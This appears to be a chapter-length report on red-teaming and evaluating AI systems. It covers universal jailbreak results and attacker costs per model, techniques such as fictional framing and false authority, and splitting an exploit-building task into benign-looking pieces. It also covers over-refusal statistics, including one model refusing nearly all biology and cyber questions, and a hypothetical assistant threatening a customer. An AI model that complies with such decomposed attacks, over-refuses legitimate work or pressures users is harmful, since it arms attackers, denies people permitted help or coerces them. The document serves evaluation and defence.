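Testers of advanced models look especially for a *universal jailbreak*, which works across many kinds of harmful request, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

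AISI also found that the work was getting harder for some models. In one test of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. In another, on a model released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new technique, roughly 40 times as long. Two models are too few to show a trend, and AISI describes the progress as uneven. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave AISI's figures as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

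In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI compared four companies' models by attacker cost. For this comparison, published as *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests in five areas (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). They collected 67 techniques, many from public sources, such as fictional settings, false claims of authority and disguised text. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together 500 more. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, they ran cheap trials first and used the full set of requests only for attacks that did well.

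| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower bounds because, as with the rule of three, a test with no successes doesn't mean the success rate is zero. The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about a quarter of the successes that human reviewers recognised.

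The comparison is fair in that each model faced the same pool of attacks, but those attacks were fairly simple. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which would have cost too much to run at this scale, and they tested only chat. Both omissions matter for GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before that model's launch, some of them within hours, and the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks with software tools. OpenAI patched the specific jailbreaks before release, so the two results don't contradict each other, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. FAR.AI's summary calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and its zero is best read as a sign that GPT-5.6 Sol resists simple attacks.

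Fable 5 has held up better. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If so, AISI's record of breaking every system no longer stands, although a universal jailbreak may exist that the testers didn't find.

In September 2026 Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written cyber prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack skill and 20 tactics for getting the model to comply. Another model judged whether each reply was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues report violations on 44% of prompts for the worst model, whose weights are public, on less than 16% for every closed model from a leading developer, and on less than 1% for the best two. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models need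 testing. But the design probably understates the danger, because each attack was a single message. Even a rate just below 1% would mean up to 18 prompts that worked, and an attacker who finds one of them can use it again. Scale advises clients to test models as coding agents that write and run programs, because that is how attackers use them.

In September 2026, developers reported improvement on their own tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it did not refuse would still be a high rate if an attacker could make many attempts, but this test covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has other safeguards.

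For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired outside testers. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It succeeded on none of the first group and two of the second. (Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.)

Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help build working attacks on publicly known software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 never produced a complete attack on its own. But in ten sessions, the testers split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with them. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the crucial steps.

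Anthropic doesn't count these as failures, because its policy permits each piece. Scale's rules are stricter within a single conversation. Under them, three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as providing the tool. Neither rule quite fits an attacker who spreads the work over several conversations and two companies' models. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well unaided, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution small. Checking this would require running the same tasks without Fable 5.1.

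### Experts, crowds and programs

In FAR.AI's tests, 77% of an expert's 500 attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of those generated by random search. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert and random search tended to do best on the same combinations of model and subject. Across ten combinations, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise sharpened attacks on weak points that random search already exposes. A developer with little money could therefore use random search to decide where to send its experts. That conclusion holds only for attacks built from the same 67 techniques, though. AISI's seven-hour jailbreak needed a new technique, which recombining a fixed list would not have produced.

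Crowds know about harms that a small team of security specialists wouldn't think of. NIST's 2024 pilot accepted any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Besides attacking the television guide, they tried to get dangerous food advice from a meal planner and factual errors from a travel adviser. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the organisers then drew the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers, so the open event also helped them find talent. A third exercise, in Singapore, looked for bias across nine countries and languages, where the testers' knowledge of local insults and stereotypes mattered more than their technical skill. But crowds are harder to steer, and a harm that nobody tried to cause may look the same in the results as one that the system resisted.

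Automated attackers can run continuously and repeat exactly the same test after every fix. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. The type of attack program matters as well as the amount of computing. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three other models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the models' replies, a type FAR.AI left out.

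A program may also be too weak for its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and found that attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a developer tests its newest model with an older one, attacks may therefore fail because the attacker is weak rather than because the new model is well defended. This pattern is weaker with human attackers. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work the developer put into its defences.

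For the refund assistant, employees who have handled fraud can write the first attacks. A program can then vary them and repeat them after each change to the assistant. A few dozen customers, offered small prizes for successful attacks, can look for ones that the employees and the program missed.

### Does the system help people do more harm?

A jailbreak shows that an attacker can get an answer, but not that the answer is correct, that the attacker can use it, or that a search engine wouldn't have served as well. *Human uplift* studies test whether the system's help makes a difference by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. Researchers randomly assign participants to the two groups, give both the same task and time, and have graders score the results without knowing who had help. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so the task is usually a legitimate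 one that requires some of the same skills.

In a study that AISI reported in December 2025, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

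Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. If only 2% of the internet group had succeeded, about 9% of the AI group would have. For a very dangerous task, the second case might be more worrying, because the 9% would include people who had almost no chance without AI.

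Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out. AISI reports that novices with a model's help can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more did better. The second finding is weaker evidence, because more determined participants may have both consulted the model more and worked harder.

Uplift studies normally measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and jailbreak tests measure how hard it is to get past them. A developer needs both, because an easy jailbreak does little damage if the model offers almost no uplift, but if the uplift is large, even a jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work may not be enough to deter a well-funded group.

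The shop can run a small version by giving twenty testers the same false stories. Ten use the assistant, ten write to the staff as customers do now, and the shop compares how much money each group obtains. If the staff already approve 5% of false claims, an assistant that approves 6% adds a modest loss per claim. But the assistant answers in seconds and at any hour, so the shop should also compare how much each group obtains in an evening.

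### The case against red teaming as practised

Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results. They add that without a process for tracking and fixing each problem found, and checking that the fix caused no new ones, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

The results above support the complaint about standards. AISI measures hours, FAR.AI measures dollars, Scale measures the share of single prompts, and OpenAI measures the share of refusals, and no formula converts one into another. FAR.AI uses "universal" to mean more than 75% of the requests in one area, while Anthropic uses it to mean access to a whole class of harmful behaviour. The complaint about follow-up is harder to judge from outside, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe repairs and retests mostly in their own publications, and smaller companies often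 publish nothing.

Majumdar and colleagues make six recommendations. Red teams should examine how parts of a system interact, work alongside ordinary testing, and consider attacks that exploit several AI agents at once. Findings about the model should change the plan for the whole system, and vice versa. Developers should keep watching for changes in behaviour after release. The most concrete proposal is a shared system for reporting flaws, with standard forms, a centre that passes each report to every affected company, and legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith. Many jailbreaks work on more than one company's model, so a private report to a single developer can leave the others exposed.

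Several organisations have since proposed partial remedies. OWASP's manual includes reporting and repair in the testing process and calls for reproducible findings. FAR.AI has published a minimal standard, under which a model should withstand known attacks that require few resources and that other developers already block. Meeting this standard is easy to check but is little evidence that a model can withstand skilled attackers. Microsoft has formed an alliance with universities and regional experts, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents as a way to find risks that Microsoft's own team might miss.

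Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with help from partners. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find it. If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

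That is sensible for a single finding, and it would have given Anthropic and the government a shared scale in June. Its weakness is that the baseline includes other companies' models. If one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models rate as less severe, although the public is no safer. Each developer could then relax its safeguards by pointing to the others. FAR.AI instead concludes that the weakest model should be repaired first, because attackers can go to it.

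The shop can answer the complaint about follow-up without an industry standard by keeping a list of every attack that worked, with the name of the person responsible for the repair and the date of the retest. At each retest, it can also run the widow's request again to check that blocking a fraudster hasn't blocked her too.

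## How do testers decide that an output is harmful or wrong?

A failure rate depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight automated graders on the same set of replies from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. One grader counted 1.9% of the 520 Llama-3 replies as successful attacks, and another counted 7.7%. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under the first grader and more dangerous under the second. One of the researchers labelled all the replies by hand and found little difference between the models. The first grader had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while the second had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

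Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

### From a worry to a rule

Suppose the shop worries that its assistant will give dangerous advice about faulty heaters. Two employees could read the same reply and disagree about whether it was dangerous, so the shop needs a written policy that both would apply in the same way. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write such a policy for a model that classifies text, and the advice works for human graders too. The policy should contain instructions for the grader, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and short examples of both.

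The shop's rule might be that a reply fails if it encourages a customer to open, rewire or keep using a heater they have described as faulty. "Run it on low until the replacement comes" would fail, but "Check that the plug is fully in the socket" would pass because the customer can do that with the heater switched off. These examples help more than a reply such as "unplug it and send it back", which no grader would question. OpenAI also advises leaving out words like "usually", stating which rule wins when two conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

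The rule should also specify whether a reply fails because the model did what the user asked or because the result could hurt someone. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A grader that checks only for refusals would count this as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successful attacks even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

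A pass or fail mark doesn't distinguish a slightly rude reply from a lethal one, so testers often grade severity as well. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and describes levels 1, 3 and 5 for each kind of harm. For treatment advice, suggesting a saline rinse is level 1 and "stop your insulin" is level 5. A reply's overall score is that of its worst harm. The scores aren't added together because the levels only rank harms by severity, so five level 1 harms don't equal one level 5 harm.

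The severity of an agent's failure depends on what it did as well as what it wrote. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades actions on seven levels, according to whether they can be undone, whether they reach another party, and whether they give the agent more access. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let the agent leak information to an outsider. By the same reasoning, the shop should treat emailing a customer's address to a stranger as worse than issuing a refund it can recover.

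To turn severity scores into a failure rate, testers must also choose a cutoff. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same set of scores from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. Testers should therefore choose the cutoff before they see the results, and publish it.

### Scoring the request and the response

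Scale AI's graders score both the request and the reply, then combine the scores to set the severity, because the same reply can be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. Oathout and colleagues explain that the more harmful the request, the less the model has to provide to fail. If a user names a victim, the model fails by describing a method. If the user asks a defensive question, it fails only if it returns something like working attack code.

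Separate scores also matter because a model can do more than comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as it safely can, with unsafe outputs penalized in proportion to their severity. If a user asks how to bypass a heater's safety switch, a good reply might explain what the switch does and how to get it repaired. A grader with only two labels, "complied" and "refused", has no correct label for that reply.

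### Why over-refusal needs its own score

The *harmful compliance* rate is the share of harmful requests that a system answers unsafely, and the over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. A developer can often lower either rate by letting the other rise.

Suppose the refund assistant gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The shop tests it on 1,000 honest requests and 100 fraudulent ones. With a high threshold, it refuses 10 honest customers (1%) and pays 30 fraudsters (30%). With a lower threshold, it pays only 5 fraudsters (5%) but refuses 120 honest customers (12%), including the widow. Lowering the threshold cuts successful fraud sixfold but doesn't make the assistant any better at telling the two groups apart.

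*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates in 21 models whose weights are public. These are four of them on one benchmark:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Llama and DeepSeek look like opposite settings of the same threshold, but Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. A developer can therefore improve both by making the model better at recognising harm. Many wrong refusals were reactions to single words. For example, Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a computer program. These are small, older models, so the figures don't describe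 current products.

Over-refusal also complicated tests of a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, which passes blocked questions to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Anthropic told Axios that it had set the safeguards conservatively at first (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change to the biology safeguards in August 2026 reduced handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fewer handovers are an improvement only if harmful compliance stays low, so testers need to measure harmful compliance again after the change.

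### Checking whether an answer is true

When a question has one correct answer, such as the last day for returning a coat, testers can compare the reply with a reference answer. For longer texts, the reference may be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 reference notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of medical consultations. Every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An AI system that summarised those consultations correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the reference.

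Another method is to split a long answer into claims and check each one. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) does this for political news. Each claim must make sense by itself, be specific enough to check, make only one assertion, and keep the meaning of the original answer. In May 2026, 4.30% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.7's answers were false, compared with 3.62% for Grok 4.3. But 42.9% of Grok's answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 41.1% of Claude's, partly because Grok made more claims per answer. The second measure matters more to a reader who relies on the whole answer, and it shows that many answers can contain an error even when few claims are false.

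If an answer cites sources, testers need to check that each source exists and supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the quotes Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its clinical claims. When an AI grader searched the rest of the material the model had read, the figure rose to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from quoting too little evidence rather than inventing claims, but a doctor who read only the quotes couldn't have fully confirmed most of the claims.

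The result also depends on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automated checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search product. One marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked unsupported by both. A stricter checker isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), strict checkers accepted only about a quarter of the claims that were supported by their sources.

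Testers can also reword a factual question and look for contradictory answers, at least one of which must be wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way. Rewording usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, but in the worst cases the models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of questions. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that a model is right, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

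### Omissions and misplaced confidence

An answer can contain only true claims and still mislead. Suppose a customer asks what to do with a faulty heater, and the assistant explains the deadline and free postage for returning it but doesn't tell her to stop using it. Every claim is correct, so the answer's *precision* is 100%. But it includes only two of the three facts she needed, so its *recall* is 67%. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) scores both, which requires a list of the necessary facts.

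Without such a list, AI graders are bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single flaw, and measured how often they scored the flawed note lower. The graders did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where random guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the graders' instructions didn't help much. Detection improved when a grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

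Fox and colleagues also found reference notes that recorded a doctor's guess as fact, such as "I think you've got a little contusion" becoming a definite diagnosis. A scoring rule should count this as an error even if the diagnosis later proves correct, because the doctor was less certain than the note implies. When a system gives its confidence as a number, testers can group its answers by that number and count how many in each group are right. If only 70 of the 100 answers that the refund assistant rated 95% certain are right, customers and employees will trust it too much.

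### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree often without exercising any judgement. Suppose each flags a random 5% of replies. They will both pass 90.25% of the replies and both flag 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

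If the two graders agree on 95% of replies, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha (α) has a similar scale and can be used with more than two graders.

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI grader and mental health experts agreed 78% to 87% of the time on whether a chatbot counsellor's reply was harmful. But κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39, because one verdict was much more common than the other.

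### Experts, crowds and AI graders

Testers usually rely on experts' judgment, but experts don't always agree. Wilde and colleagues had specialists with fact-checking experience judge whether claims about the news were true, and their agreement (α) was only 0.39. The specialists mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the rule, for example on whether the evidence supported the word "most". More senior experts settled the disputes. Agreement was higher (α = 0.72) on whether an answer was politically neutral, for which the project had written a detailed decision procedure.

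Their AI graders showed the same pattern. Measured against the experts' final labels, they had an F1 score of 0.85 on neutrality but only 0.69 on factual claims, where they rejected too many true ones. F1 combines precision (the share of a grader's verdicts of one kind that are correct) and recall (the share of cases of that kind that it finds), averaged here over both verdicts. However, when a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of cases. Some of the apparent grading errors were therefore errors in the experts' labels.

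Crowd workers, who are paid members of the public, cost less than experts but can be poor judges of technical quality. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers and experts rated whether summaries matched their sources, and their agreement was worse than chance (α = −0.35), while an AI grader, Gemma 3, reached 0.65. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings of the same dangerous content could change by 100 points when only the wording changed. The shop could still ask a crowd whether a reply is rude or confusing, since its customers are the best judges of that.

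AI graders are more reliable on some tasks than others. In *IatroBench* (2026), an AI grader and a physician gave the same score for harm from omissions in 69% of 100 medical replies, the same rate as between two physicians. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI graders were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, though better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Al Hasan and Biswas's two AI graders agreed closely on which replies were refusals (κ of 0.85) but much less on harm. One put a model's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

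A detailed rule can improve agreement between graders. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of medical facts without a written rule, agreement (κ) was 0.18. It was 0.66 with a detailed written rule, but that comparison used a different pair of models and more facts, so the rule may not explain the whole gain.

A poor scoring rule can hide problems that the grader has recorded. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automated pass or fail check flagged none. A separate AI grader could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service, and the pass or fail check didn't use those scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about faulty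 order confirmations or shopping carts and filed 113 of them under brand voice. Before trusting a similar grading system, the shop should test it on a conversation that ends in a wrong refund and confirm that it fails the conversation.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If testers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the failure rate it reports. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The outputs it flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

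observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of the refund assistant's replies. The true rate of bad replies is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 230 are bad, and the grader flags 207 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,770 acceptable replies, or about 293, so more than half of the 500 flagged replies are false alarms.

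To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration set of outputs that the grader has also scored. When failures are rare, small errors in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the specificity in this example were 95% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 99%, the rate would be about 4.5%. A calibration set with 100 acceptable replies is too small to distinguish these cases reliably. Estimating the corrected rate to within about one percentage point would take roughly 1,500 acceptable replies, so the shop should devote most of its labelling to them.

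The correction fails in three cases. If the grader flags fewer outputs than its false alarms alone should produce, which at 97% specificity means less than 3%, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero, but that doesn't prove that there were no failures. If sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, the grader is no better than chance, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. If a grader never flags anything, as with the coffee brand's pass or fail check, its output contains no information to correct.

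The formula also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the new outputs as it was on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one calibration can be reused for several models only if this holds. If the shop switches to a model that writes more persuasive wrong answers, the grader may miss more of them, and the shop will need new labels. Lee and colleagues also treat the human labels as correct, which is hard to defend when experts agree as little as Wilde and colleagues' fact-checkers did.

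### When one alarming output is credible evidence

Suppose a tester reports that the refund assistant threatened to close a customer's account if she complained. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns against relying on such anecdotes. It compares research on whether AI systems scheme against people to earlier attempts to teach apes language, which caused great excitement but failed because of researcher bias, a lack of rigour and unclear standards of evidence. It asks AI researchers to use control conditions and state their theories more clearly.

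The shop should first save the full conversation and confirm that the assistant wrote the threat. It can then repeat the conversation 200 times from the same starting point. Twelve threats would suggest a rate of about 6%. If there are none, the rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5%, but the shop still shouldn't dismiss the original threat.

To help explain the result, the shop can run the same conversation without the complaint as a baseline, and again without the tester's instruction to "be firm". If the threats are equally common without the complaint, the assistant isn't retaliating against customers who complain. If the threats stop without the instruction, the instruction probably caused them.

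The person who found the threat shouldn't be the only one to score the repeats. The shop can mix the repeats with ordinary conversations and give them all to someone who doesn't know which are which. In another review of the coffee brand's agent, reviewers reported 147 suspected problems, and only 85 remained after a second check aimed at refuting each one.

For the most serious failures, one confirmed case is enough to act on. If the assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger, the shop should block that route at once and measure the failure rate afterwards.

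## What changes when ordinary people use the system?

Graders who score an assistant's replies can't tell what the customer did next. A customer may leave out important details, or read the correct deadline for posting a parcel and still post it late. To find such failures, testers need to have ordinary people use the system and then score what they decide.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, since real patients also have to work out what is relevant. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of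 action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined they were the patient. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' lists. Each group supplied 600 responses.

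The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, that means about 47% of the control group did.

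The chatbot groups didn't differ significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action, which matters more to a patient than naming the illness. About 43% of participants chose correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models weren't very good at this decision on their own, either, so a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly about 44% of the time.

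### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues checked which conditions the chatbots mentioned in the conversations. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average success rate was about 26 percentage points lower in the conversations than when the chatbots were given the full scenario, and at least another 34 points lower in the users' final answers.

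Part of the first loss occurred because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario complained of severe stomach pains but didn't say where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

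Two participants given the brain bleed scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and take painkillers, and the other to go to the emergency room. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly. Bean told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that "very small words make very big differences", but this word should have made the advice more urgent, because a sudden onset is one of the main signs of a bleed. GPT-4o's mistake was to reassure the first user without asking how the headache had started, especially since the other symptoms also fit meningitis.

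The chatbots also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. Another chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Users sometimes limited the chatbot's answers by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. But some users noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and corrected it.

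The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, was larger. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Many of these users failed to adopt a correct suggestion, which is the opposite error from automation bias, a problem in which professionals follow AI recommendations that are wrong.

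People who had used GPT-4o in the trial did no better than the control group, but afterwards they were more likely to recommend chatbots for medical questions, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) found something similar when ten laypeople and five physicians rated medical answers from three companies' models. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the larger trial.

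### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict the results

To find out whether a cheaper test would have revealed the same problem, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models mostly passed. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition, and in 26 it was higher than the share who chose the right action. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The exam scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios users would find hard.

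The person who writes a medical exam question selects the symptoms that matter, describes them in medical terms and lists possible answers. Outside the exam, the patient has to do that work. The exam also ends when the model answers. It can't measure whether the model would ask about a missing symptom, or whether a worried person would pick the right suggestion out of two or three.

A simulated patient should be more realistic, because it has to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, with instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times on each scenario, 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time.

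The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios would cause trouble, so a tester could not correct its overly high results by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing an action, real users did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results.

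Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Because one model played every patient, ten runs may provide little more evidence than one. Real users forget different things, ask different questions and trust the chatbot to different degrees.

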